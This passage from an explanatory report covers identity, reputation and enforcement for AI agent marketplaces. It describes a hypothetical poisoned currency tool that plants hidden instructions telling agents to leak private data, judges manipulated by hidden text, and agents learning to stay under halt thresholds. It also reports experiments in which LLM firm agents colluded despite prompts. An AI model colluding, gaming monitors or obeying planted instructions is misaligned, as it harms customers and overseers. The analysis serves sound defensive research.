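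In his design, most reasoning runs as usual on ordinary machines. The valuable part is a controller that has learned, from experience in many fields, which reasoning step to try next. The network splits this controller into cryptographic pieces and spreads them over many machines. When an agent needs guidance, a group of machines uses secure multiparty computation, which computes a joint result without revealing anyone's piece. The agent learns only the next step, and no machine holds the whole controller. For riskier tasks, the network would require a larger group, drawn from each field the task depends on.

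The aim can be written as

F < θ < C

where C is what the whole network can do, F is the most that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract from it, and θ is the level of ability at which a separate copy could cause a catastrophe. Goertzel argues that this need not make the network much less capable. Several ways of organising the reasoning may work almost equally well, and its builders can choose one that is hard to copy.

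He concedes several weaknesses. An attacker could watch the controller's outputs for a long time and train an imitation, so the network would have to limit and monitor requests. One carelessly handled log file could expose the controller. A new network would lack the protection until its controller had learned enough from enough machines. The design also does nothing to stop an authorised group from using the network for harm.

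More basically, dangerous abilities may not reside in the shared controller. If a model that fits on one company's machines can do the dangerous task, nobody needs to steal the controller. That seems a serious possibility, since individual models have improved quickly and people can already download capable ones. The condition would also be hard to verify, because F depends on the best attack anyone could devise, including attacks no one has thought of yet.

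Making a network hard to copy would also remove a protection for its members. If Mastodon's developers abused their position, other people could take the code and continue without them, and users who dislike an administrator can move to another server. Members who left Goertzel's network couldn't take its most valuable part with them, so whoever controlled the groups of machines would have more power over members than any fediverse administrator has over users. Goertzel acknowledges that the network would still need effective human governance, whether democratic or decentralised in some other way.

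Those groups offer protection only if their members are independent. Someone who registered enough machines under different names could form a group alone and use the controller at will. The network would need a way to tell whether machines belong to separate participants or to one person before it could rely on its groups to keep anyone out.

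## Identity and reputation for AI agents

A ban works only if others can recognise the banned party when it returns. If new names are easy to get, the freelance programmer can escape a ban on his comparison service, and he can also use several names at once. Posing as many independent parties is called a Sybil attack. He could, for example, praise his own service from ten accounts or fill a group whose members are supposed to be independent.

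### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many members of a network. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that, without an authority to vouch for identities, members can prevent this only under conditions that no large network meets.

A member can use cryptography to show that its messages all come from the same party. It generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret, and shares the public key. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. But a computer can generate thousands of key pairs very quickly, so two keys may belong to the same party.

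Strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a checker could send every identity a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. Douceur found four limits on such tests:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members. If a phone has to be able to pass, someone who rents as much computing power as 10,000 phones can pass as 10,000 members.
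- If the checker doesn't test everyone at the same moment, one party can take the test repeatedly and pass as any number of members.
- If members accept anyone for whom q existing members vouch, a cheat who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for unlimited others.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even a cheat with one weak computer can present a different identity to each group of q members. In a network of 1,000 honest members that requires ten vouchers, he gets 100 identities.

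Douceur's model favours defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can flood the network. But his result also assumes that no authority exists, and an authority can be easy to overlook. A network that identifies machines by their IP addresses, for instance, relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. The result also concerns only telling identities apart, so a network that can't do this may still be able to limit what anyone gains from a fake identity.

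### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew a lot of attention in early 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and they build a reputation score called karma. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that it found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post while posing as agents. A few days later, the site was reporting more than 1.6 million agents, according to Fortune (2026).

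A vote count on a site where owners had an average of 88 agents each is very weak evidence of how many people agree. Owning 88 agents isn't misconduct, and the average doesn't show how many owners had very large numbers of agents. The 17,000 owners were also accounts whose holders' identities hadn't been checked, so the number of people could be lower.

The database also contained the secret token that each agent used to log in. Until Moltbook fixed the problem, anyone who found the tokens could post as any agent, including those with the most karma. An agent's reputation therefore depends on how well its owner and every site that holds its secrets protect them.

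### From a key to a responsible owner

Several groups have proposed ways to connect an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Many of the proposals use two web standards. A decentralised identifier is a name that leads to a public document containing the agent's keys and address. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent, such as which company operates it. If the programmer's service used both, a shopping agent could check it as follows:

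1. **Key pair.** The programmer generates a key pair and publishes the public key under a decentralised identifier. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) notes that the published document need not reveal who he is.
2. **Credential.** An issuer checks a claim about the service and signs a statement. The service keeps this credential and, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains, can show others only the parts they need.
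3. **Verified owner.** The issuer checks the programmer's passport or company registration and links the credential to him. Reid and colleagues propose at most one root credential per person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner.
4. **Check.** The shopping agent sends a random number, which the service signs with its private key. The shopping agent checks that signature, the issuer's signature and the expiry date, and decides whether it trusts the issuer.
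5. **Revocation.** If a thief copies the private key, or the programmer breaks the issuer's rules, the issuer withdraws the credential.

| Step | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The same key signed earlier messages | Who holds the key, or how many others they hold |
| Credential | The issuer made this statement | That the issuer checked it carefully |
| Verified owner | The issuer has linked the agent to a named person or company | That the owner is honest, or isn't fronting for someone else |
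| Check | The other party can use the private key now | Which model and instructions it runs |
| Revocation | The issuer no longer backs the credential | That everyone who relies on it has heard |

Revoking a credential is especially hard without a central service that everyone consults. According to Reid and colleagues, current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. If a credential expires after one day, a thief can use it for at most a day, but the issuer must renew it daily for as long as the agent runs.

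Even if every step of the identity check works, a valid identity only shows who is responsible for an agent. A fraudster can have a valid identity, and an honest owner can replace the agent's model an hour after the check without changing its keys. The law determines whether a victim can make the owner pay.

Identity alone doesn't exclude anyone. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found that none fully defines how a community admits and removes members, so someone has to add those rules and apply them.

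### How browser makers police website certificates

The web already has a working system of this kind. When the shopper opens a retailer's website, the site sends her browser a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm who controls the domain name.

Certificates once cost money and took manual work to obtain. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in 2015, made them free and automatic. Its software gives an applicant a particular file to put on the website, or a record to add to the domain's settings, and then checks that it is there.

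Certificate authorities enter new certificates in public logs, which help people detect mistakes. Chrome has required this logging since 2018. The owner of a domain can search the logs for certificates it never requested. In 2015, Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

Browser makers punish certificate authorities by refusing to accept their certificates. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018 after further failures at the company, which had by then sold the business to a competitor. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, another authority, because it had repeatedly failed to comply with the rules. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions, and Entrust sold its public certificate business in early 2025. Websites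 could keep using their existing Entrust certificates until they expired, which gave them time to switch.

Certificate authorities are one of the clearest cases of exclusion working. Hardly anyone will buy a certificate that the main browsers reject, and an excluded authority can't easily come back under a new name, because browser makers examine each applicant before they trust it. Like the card networks, browser makers discipline a limited number of intermediaries instead of millions of sites.

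The website certificate system enforces a narrow norm. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. A site that imitates a bank to steal passwords can get a valid certificate for its own domain.

Let's Encrypt is also a weaker precedent for agents than it appears. It is cheap because a computer can check who controls a domain, but checking that two applicants are different people is harder to automate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which is expensive and slow at scale. A free, automatic issuer could give every agent a lasting name, but one owner could still collect thousands of them.

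Public logs would also reveal fewer false credentials. A retailer could search them for credentials that falsely named it as an agent's owner, but if a careless issuer had accepted an invented person, nobody would be looking for that name.

### Who could punish a careless issuer

No one yet plays the role for AI agents that browser makers play for the web. Reid and colleagues say there is no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials, and no single party has the standing or funding to create one. They suggest a government-funded standards body, but no such body has taken this on.

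The companies behind popular agents are the most likely to discipline issuers. Their software would check the credentials, so they could stop trusting a bad issuer for all their users at once. A standards body could decide which issuers deserve trust, but it would depend on these companies to act on its decisions.

Agent makers would have a conflict of interest, because they would decide which outside agents could reach their customers while selling agents of their own. Some may also be issuers. Microsoft already offers businesses a managed directory of agent identities, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). Google has a similar conflict on the web, since it makes Chrome and issues certificates. This is tolerable because browser makers publish their requirements, and Mozilla has certificate authorities explain their failures in public. Agent makers could do the same,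 and an issuer would then have a much better chance to defend itself than a merchant has under Mastercard's rules.

### Reputation on a blockchain

Once an agent has a lasting identity, others can attach a record of its conduct to that identity. The simplest reputation score is the average of past ratings. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. An average of 95 from three customers should count for less than the same average from 3,000.

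ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that no single party can quietly edit. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum the following January. It has three registries:

- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
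- The **Reputation Registry** stores ratings. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.
- The **Validation Registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might do the job again, for example, with a deposit that it loses if it lies.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* calls its identifiers "censorship-resistant", so no operator is supposed to be able to take one away. This protects honest agents from an unfair registry, but it also prevents the registry from revoking a dishonest agent's identity. Owners can also transfer identities, so a thief who bought one with excellent ratings would start with those ratings. *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate reputations, and it expects other companies to build filters.

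Xiong and colleagues examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without a declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked to others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
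| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers looked for linked reviewers by tracing which account first sent money to each one and grouping those with the same source. A shared source suggests a link but doesn't prove it, because a company might fund accounts for unrelated customers. One account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses. But reviewers in the largest groups gave many agents the same scores with the same labels, which suggests automation.

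The scores would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. The same field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars. An agent's scores on different blockchains showed no significant correlation, so a bad record on one may not carry over to another. The Validation Registry was not yet in use on these blockchains.

NANDA, a project that began at MIT, is building a registry without a blockchain at its centre. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes a small index that links to a longer signed file about each agent, called AgentFacts. Companies and governments can keep their own registries and link them to the index, so NANDA doesn't have to be an authority over all of them. Its designers aim for revocation in under a second, but the index lets others keep temporary copies of its records, and someone who relies on an old copy could miss a revocation.

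Reid and colleagues say that NANDA's planned reputation signals include accuracy, timeliness and the number of incidents. These would come from agents' reports about one another, and no operator would be responsible for the resulting score. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a more detailed identity record, adds that NANDA doesn't fully define how to link an agent to its owner or combine reputation data. A registry needs the link to an owner to discount fake reviews.

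### Ten accounts and one owner

Suppose the programmer's service has ratings from 20 separate customers that average 70 out of 100, and a popular shopping agent uses only services that score at least 80. The programmer opens ten accounts and gives himself 100 from each. The average becomes

(20 × 70 + 10 × 100) / 30 = 80

and his service qualifies. If the registry knew that one person owned all ten accounts, it could count them as one vote:

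(20 × 70 + 1 × 100) / 21 ≈ 71.4

If it also knew that this person owned the service, it could discard that vote and return the score to 70.

In general, raising an average of m over n ratings to a target τ takes

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. The cost of manipulation grows with the number of honest ratings, but most agents have few. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single top rating would lift the median agent to 90 on each blockchain. On Base a rating typically cost $0.0027, so the programmer's ten would cost him less than three cents. There was little to steal so far, since the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, but that was still 259 times the cost of the rating.

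ERC-8004 doesn't cap ratings at 100, and it allows large negative ones. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting the size of ratings or using their median would prevent this. Neither would stop someone with enough accounts from manipulating the score, so Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting each owner's influence.

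Under a rule of one vote per owner, the programmer could still pay ten strangers to review his service, since each would be a real person with a valid identity. The main benefit of the rule is that this would cost him much more than three cents. Xiong and colleagues also want reviewers to prove that they paid for the service. By itself, this wouldn't stop the programmer, who could pay his own service from ten accounts and get back everything except the fees.

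Another approach limits losses without counting identities. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of these trust links connects them, with enough unused trust at every step. Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to the programmer's accounts. He can create thousands more accounts that trust one another without limit, but honest agents never have more than $20 at risk with him at one time. A successful deal frees the trust for reuse, and a complaint uses it up. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

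This doesn't contradict Douceur, because AgentValve works without determining which identities are separate. Someone still has to choose the honest agents from which the network of trust starts, and a new seller has to pay one of them for its first link. The limit also covers only payments, so it doesn't cover a shopper's loss if the comparison service sells her requests.

### Why criticism gets lost

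Reputation deters misconduct only if people hear about bad experiences. Reid and colleagues report that when language models pass on and combine others' opinions, they give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. The researchers cite *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), which simulated agents that judged each interaction, decided whether to gossip about it and chose a listener.

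A modest bias in what agents report can make a poor service look acceptable. Suppose half of a service's 100 customers are unhappy, and their agents pass on 90% of the praise but only 50% of the criticism. Others hear 45 good reports and 25 bad ones, so the service seems to satisfy about 64% of its customers.

Language models may also be too lenient when they judge reputations. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found current models "overly forgiving" and unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum. Gossip was rarer on Moltbook, and once an early reply agreed with a judgement, others tended not to challenge it. This is weak evidence about agents because people could pose as them on Moltbook, but it suggests that a planted compliment or a false accusation might go unchallenged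 for longer among agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend that reputation systems reward negative reports, though this could also encourage false ones. Another option is to automate reporting, so that the language model doesn't decide whether to report. A shopping agent's maker could have its software record after every purchase whether the goods arrived and whether the price matched the offer, and send the results to the registry. This would work for facts that software can check, but not for a biased ranking that nobody has noticed.

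### What identity checks cost

The first drawback is the loss of privacy. If the shopper's agent named her in every deal, separate services could easily combine their records about her. Friedman and Resnick's remedy, a single permanent pseudonym for each person in each marketplace, would make this harder and still allow one vote per owner. But the programmer would have separate pseudonyms too, so a ban in one marketplace wouldn't apply to him in the next. Making bans easier to share between marketplaces would also make it easier for them to track honest users.

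Like entry fees, identity checks are a bigger burden for a hobbyist than for a large company. Some honest developers also lack documents that a foreign issuer will accept. A public subsidy could cover the cost of a check, but it wouldn't help a developer whom issuers refuse to serve.

People who run agents on their own computers may have no one to issue them credentials. Reid and colleagues observe that commercial platforms can issue credentials for their own agents but have no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. A banned agent could return without its credential if services accepted every agent that lacked one, but rejecting all such agents would exclude many honest users of open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

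A service could compromise by accepting unidentified agents when little can go wrong and requiring a verified owner when the stakes are higher. ERC-8004 describes a similar approach, with lighter checks for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis. But price is a poor guide to the stakes. The comparison service, for example, is free to shoppers but could keep a copy of every request.

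## Rules written into protocols and markets

An identity check can tie the freelance programmer to his comparison service, but someone still has to decide whether he broke a rule and what the penalty should be. Engineers could build these decisions into the protocol that connects agents, so the same rules apply wherever people use it. Alternatively, a company could run a market with its own rules and admit only services whose owners accept them.

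### What today's protocols can express

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five protocols for six functions that a community of agents might need to govern itself: membership, structured deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. Each protocol earned 2 points for every function its specification fully defined and 1 for every function it partly defined, for a maximum of 12.

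| Protocol | Purpose | Functions it partly defines | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Negotiating through structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Recording identity and reputation | Membership, audit | 2 |

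No protocol fully defined any of the six functions, and none had a mechanism for voting, dissent or escalation. Even the partial scores are generous. A2A got its point because agents can publish Agent Cards in directories, though the protocol has no way to admit or expel anyone. ERC-8004 got its point for audit because the blockchain it runs on records every transaction.

If several makers of shopping agents wanted to vote on expelling the programmer's service, A2A could carry their votes as ordinary messages. But it doesn't define who may vote, how many votes are enough, or what an agent must do with the result. A2A allows extensions that could define all this, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one. They thought extensions might narrow the gap considerably within 6 to 12 months.

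Enforcement may still be possible despite the low scores, because Kang and Diponegoro counted only what a specification defines. They acknowledge that people can build governance on top of it. Browser makers, for example, can punish a careless certificate authority even though the certificate format contains no voting rules.

A more serious problem is that enforcement isn't one of the six functions. Kang and Diponegoro treat it as part of deliberation and voting, and leave payments and incentives to a separate layer. But a vote can only settle what the rule is or whether someone broke it. Somebody has to notice the breach before the vote and impose the penalty afterwards. Kang and Diponegoro base their list partly on *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom's book about how communities manage shared resources. Reid and colleagues cite the same book for the importance of monitoring, enforceable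 quotas and graduated sanctions. A protocol could score 12 out of 12 even if it had no way to detect misconduct and its only penalty was expulsion.

Voting could also do harm if it came before reliable identities, since one owner with enough agents could expel an honest competitor.

### Fees, deposits and AI judges

Tomašev and colleagues would write the rules into a market. They designed it in case a network of agents collectively reaches AGI, but most of its safeguards would also apply to ordinary trade. Agents in this market get outside data only through approved interfaces, and a person checks actions such as payments before they take effect. The operator can charge fees, hold deposits and stop trade.

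A fee can discourage a harm if the operator can measure it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The operator could compare each new entry with the existing ones and charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant but little for new information. This is a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. But duplicates are sometimes useful, so each database would need its own fee formula.

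They also suggest a very small charge on every interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a shopping agent that sent 200 messages would pay 20 cents, while someone who sent ten million messages to probe other agents for weaknesses would pay $10,000. Neither kind of fee works against a harm that the operator can't see, such as a paid ranking.

For high-stakes tasks, the operator would require a deposit, which works as follows:

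1. **Deposit.** The agent's owner pays money into an account controlled by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically.
2. **Trigger.** Something suggests that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.
3. **Judge.** An independent AI overseer examines the evidence and decides whether it did.
4. **Action.** If so, the contract pays the deposit to the victim or into an insurance pool.

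The AI judge is necessary because a smart contract can check whether a payment arrived but not whether a product comparison was good. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, AI judges could also decide whether ordinary work meets its contract. The judge would compare the work with the terms and pass or fail it, and the smart contract would then release or withhold the payment.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may manipulate a judge like this, for instance by hiding instructions in the work it reads. They want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly. Like a human reviewer, the judge may also lack the evidence to tell that a retailer paid for a ranking.

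Large deposits also require an extremely accurate judge. Suppose the programmer has put down the $39,800 that would deter him from stealing a month's orders, and the judge reviews 200 orders a month. If it wrongly finds misconduct in one honest order in a thousand, he can expect to lose $7,960 a month, about eight times his income. Keeping his expected loss below $100 a month would require an error rate of no more than about one order in 80,000. He could appeal to a person, but that would make the system slower and more expensive.

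### Automatic halts

Some failures spread too fast for anyone to judge each case. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and a huge number of shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. Demand keeps swinging between sellers even though every agent is doing its job.

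Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for agents, similar to those that stop trading on stock exchanges when prices move too sharply. The trigger might be a jump in the number of transactions, a burst of new tools, or one group of agents taking over the available computing power. Monitoring software would decide when to step in by comparing these measures with set limits. It might first slow down certain agents or raise their fees, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. The market would resume once analysts had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

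Halts can fail if agents learn to stay just below the limits that trigger them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the limits and keeping them secret, and Reid and colleagues also want to hide them. But if the limits are secret, an honest owner can't tell how to avoid a halt and has little basis for arguing that one was a mistake. False alarms are likely, since a popular sale and an attack can both cause a sudden rise in traffic. Halts also don't help with slow harms, such as prices that rise gradually over several months.

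All these safeguards give the market's operator a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central systems and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

### Why safer services might lose

Tomašev and colleagues have two further worries about their own design. One is what they call the "leakage problem". A market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to the outside can also let harm out. The shopper's agent can't get her a washing machine without reaching her bank and a delivery company. A person could approve each payment, but agents may produce far more requests than people can check, and a very capable system might manipulate the reviewers.

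The other worry is that an agent that runs careful safety checks is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and buyers may not be able to tell which is safer. Tomašev and colleagues cite George Akerlof's work on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, which shows how sellers of good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose a careful comparison service costs 8 cents a request to run and a careless one costs 3 cents. Buyers would pay up to 10 cents for a request they knew was safe, and 4 cents for one they knew wasn't. If half the services are careful and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay at most 7 cents. The careful services lose a cent on every request, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only careless services remain and pay no more than 4 cents. This process, which economists call adverse selection, drives out the careful services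 even though buyers would have paid more than they cost to run.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful services charge more. This works only if careless services can't easily get the certificate, and a certificate that relied on something like ClawHub's scanners would be weak evidence. They also acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks can be hard to estimate in advance.

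A market can instead require the same checks of everyone, as its designers also propose. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, takes this idea further with a blockchain system in which separate bodies make the rules, do the work and judge it. Ruan argues that adverse selection reverses when safety is part of the system and individual participants don't have to pay for it. But somebody still has to pay for the checks, so a rival market without them could undercut the whole system, even though careless services inside it couldn't undercut careful ones. The paper is also a proposal from a project with its own digital token, and its main example is hypothetical.

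### Two firms under three sets of rules

The most direct evidence on whether rules like these change agents' behaviour comes from *Institutional AI*, a paper published in January 2026. It put language models in charge of firms in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

The experiment had two firms and two products. In the earlier experiment it replicated, the price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms made. When the firms' costs differed, each could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the $40 product was different for each firm. The table shows what these figures imply.

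| What each firm makes in a round | Price of each product | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competing: 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Dividing the market: 60 units of its cheaper product only | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| Restricting both: 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other | $70.00 | $1,550 |

The first row is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the researchers' benchmark for competition, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. When the firms divide the market, each earns $356 more a round, and customers pay about $7 more per unit.

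The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs played 15 runs under each of three sets of rules, which makes 90 runs per set:

- **No rules.** The agents simply pursued profit.
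- **Written principles.** Each agent's prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that its decisions might be monitored, but nobody penalised a breach.
- **Monitored rules.** A program called the Oracle watched for signs of collusion, and another called the Controller imposed penalties.

The Oracle used fixed formulas, with no language model, to check for firms that changed their output in step, firms whose outputs stayed close together for several rounds, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. The Controller first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a $200 minimum, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status,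 the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

Deterrence, like exclusion, requires an expected penalty at least as large as the gain. On the figures above, the lowest fine would take $630 of a firm's $1,800, so a firm would lose money by dividing the market in any round when it had to pay a fine.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how unevenly each firm split its output between the products, and how far one firm dominated each product. The second measure adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so it is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. They compared both measures with the competitive benchmark and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, one firm's dominance was more than 80% above the benchmark.

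| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written principles | Monitored rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitored rules reduced the average grade for all six pairs. Written principles had no reliable effect. They helped with Grok, whose average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is more evidence that using models from different companies is a weak safeguard.

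The threat of penalties alone was often not enough. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from repeated penalties. Even so, almost a quarter of runs ended with strong or severe collusion.

The grades may also exaggerate the benefit to customers, because they use two of the measures that the Oracle monitored. The notices advised firms to spread their output across both products. A firm could follow this advice and still restrict its total output, as in the last row of the Cournot table. In that row, the price is as high as when the firms divide the market, but the run would get a grade of 0. The lower profits suggest that competition did increase, although the fines account for some of the drop.

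### From a closed simulation to an open market

The simulation gave the enforcers advantages that nobody has in an open marketplace. The Oracle saw everything both firms produced. The researchers knew the firms' costs, so they could calculate what competition would look like. The Controller took fines directly from profits. Neither firm could leave, trade elsewhere or come back under another name.

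Each of these matters for deterrence. For example, if the Controller had to ask for the money, an owner who could return under a new name for $200 wouldn't pay a $630 fine. The experiment therefore can't show that fines would work among strangers. It does show that these models usually change their behaviour when they know about the penalties and reliably receive them. That was uncertain after the simulated town, where a Grok agent instructed to provoke conflict kept committing crimes despite its penalties.

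The paper acknowledges that two firms are a narrow test and that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. It proposes testing markets with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to each other.

Another experiment tested penalties in a market where sellers choose prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used two sellers that both ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. Under a prompt that stressed protecting profits, 76% of runs without rules ended above the competitive price. Garra then tried three remedies:

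- A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some of them above the competitive level.
- Deducting the damages that a seller could expect to owe for overcharging brought prices close to that level.
- Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect, and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market.

The damages rose with the overcharge, following Joseph Harrington's economic model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price that a cartel eventually settles on. A flat charge like Mastercard's $200,000 per offending merchant might deter firms from colluding, but it gives those that collude anyway no reason to collude less.

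The result with the third seller suggests that openness has an advantage, since new sellers can disrupt collusion even if no one detects or punishes it. But Garra's newcomer wasn't trying to make money, and a real seller who was might join the collusion instead. When Keppo and colleagues added a third profit-seeking agent to a pair, prices went up.

An operator can also make collusion harder by controlling what sellers see. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to price data weakens collusion, and they connect this finding to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which concerned information-sharing between competitors.

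The evidence on prompts is mixed. Garra's warning helped somewhat, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but the written principles in *Institutional AI* made the same model collude more. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but a market shouldn't depend on it.

Few experiments combine models from several companies with enforced rules. The four-company pricing experiment described earlier had no enforcement, and Garra's enforced rules but used only one model. *Institutional AI* enforced rules on models from different companies, but never more than two companies' models in a market. None of these experiments tested what happens when a firm can avoid a fine by moving to a market without fines.

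### Stopping a failure that crosses registries

A market operator can stop trade in its own market, but in an open marketplace a failure can spread through several registries and companies, and nobody can stop all of it.

Suppose an attacker takes over a currency-conversion tool that three registries list and thousands of agents use. The tool still returns correct exchange rates, but it adds hidden instructions for agents to send their private data to the attacker. Some agents follow the instructions, and others include them in summaries that they pass to agents at other companies, which have never used the tool.

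If one of the three registries removes the tool, the other two still list it, and agents that already have its address can keep calling it. To contain the attack, all three registries would have to remove the tool and restore safe versions of anything that depends on it. The company that hosts the tool would have to shut it down, and agent makers would have to block it and look for copies of the instructions in other messages. If any one of them waits a day, the attack can continue for that day.

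Reid and colleagues point out that most of the necessary methods already exist. Stock markets have automatic halts, software registries can restore earlier versions, and cybersecurity teams coordinate their responses to attacks. But there is not yet a way to use these methods across companies that have no common operator.

The companies have no forum for deciding on a halt. They would need to agree in advance on whom to contact, what evidence justifies a halt, who can order one and who can end it. Otherwise, each would have to work out during an attack whether a warning was genuine, and a false warning could itself be an attack on a competitor.

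Reid and colleagues also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across the whole network. A halt would interrupt honest services, whose owners might sue for lost income. Competition law could be another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to shut out a service can look like a boycott. An operator that halts too early would harm identifiable customers, while the losses it contributes to by waiting may be spread over many companies and hard to trace. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

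Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to solve this. The Agentic AI Foundation is an obvious candidate to host a forum, but it has no authority over companies that haven't joined, and it can't protect its members from lawsuits.

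## Law, and whose values are enforced

A law could give the operators of AI registries the authority and protection they need to stop an attack together. It could also bind companies that never agreed to take part. Someone who dislikes a marketplace's rules can trade elsewhere, but leaving a legal system is much harder, so it matters more whose values the law serves.

### What strangers could agree on

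*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that no AI system is simply "aligned", so we have to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to align it. The freelance programmer's comparison service is very well aligned with his interests and those of the retailers who pay for places in its ranking, but badly aligned with the shopper's.

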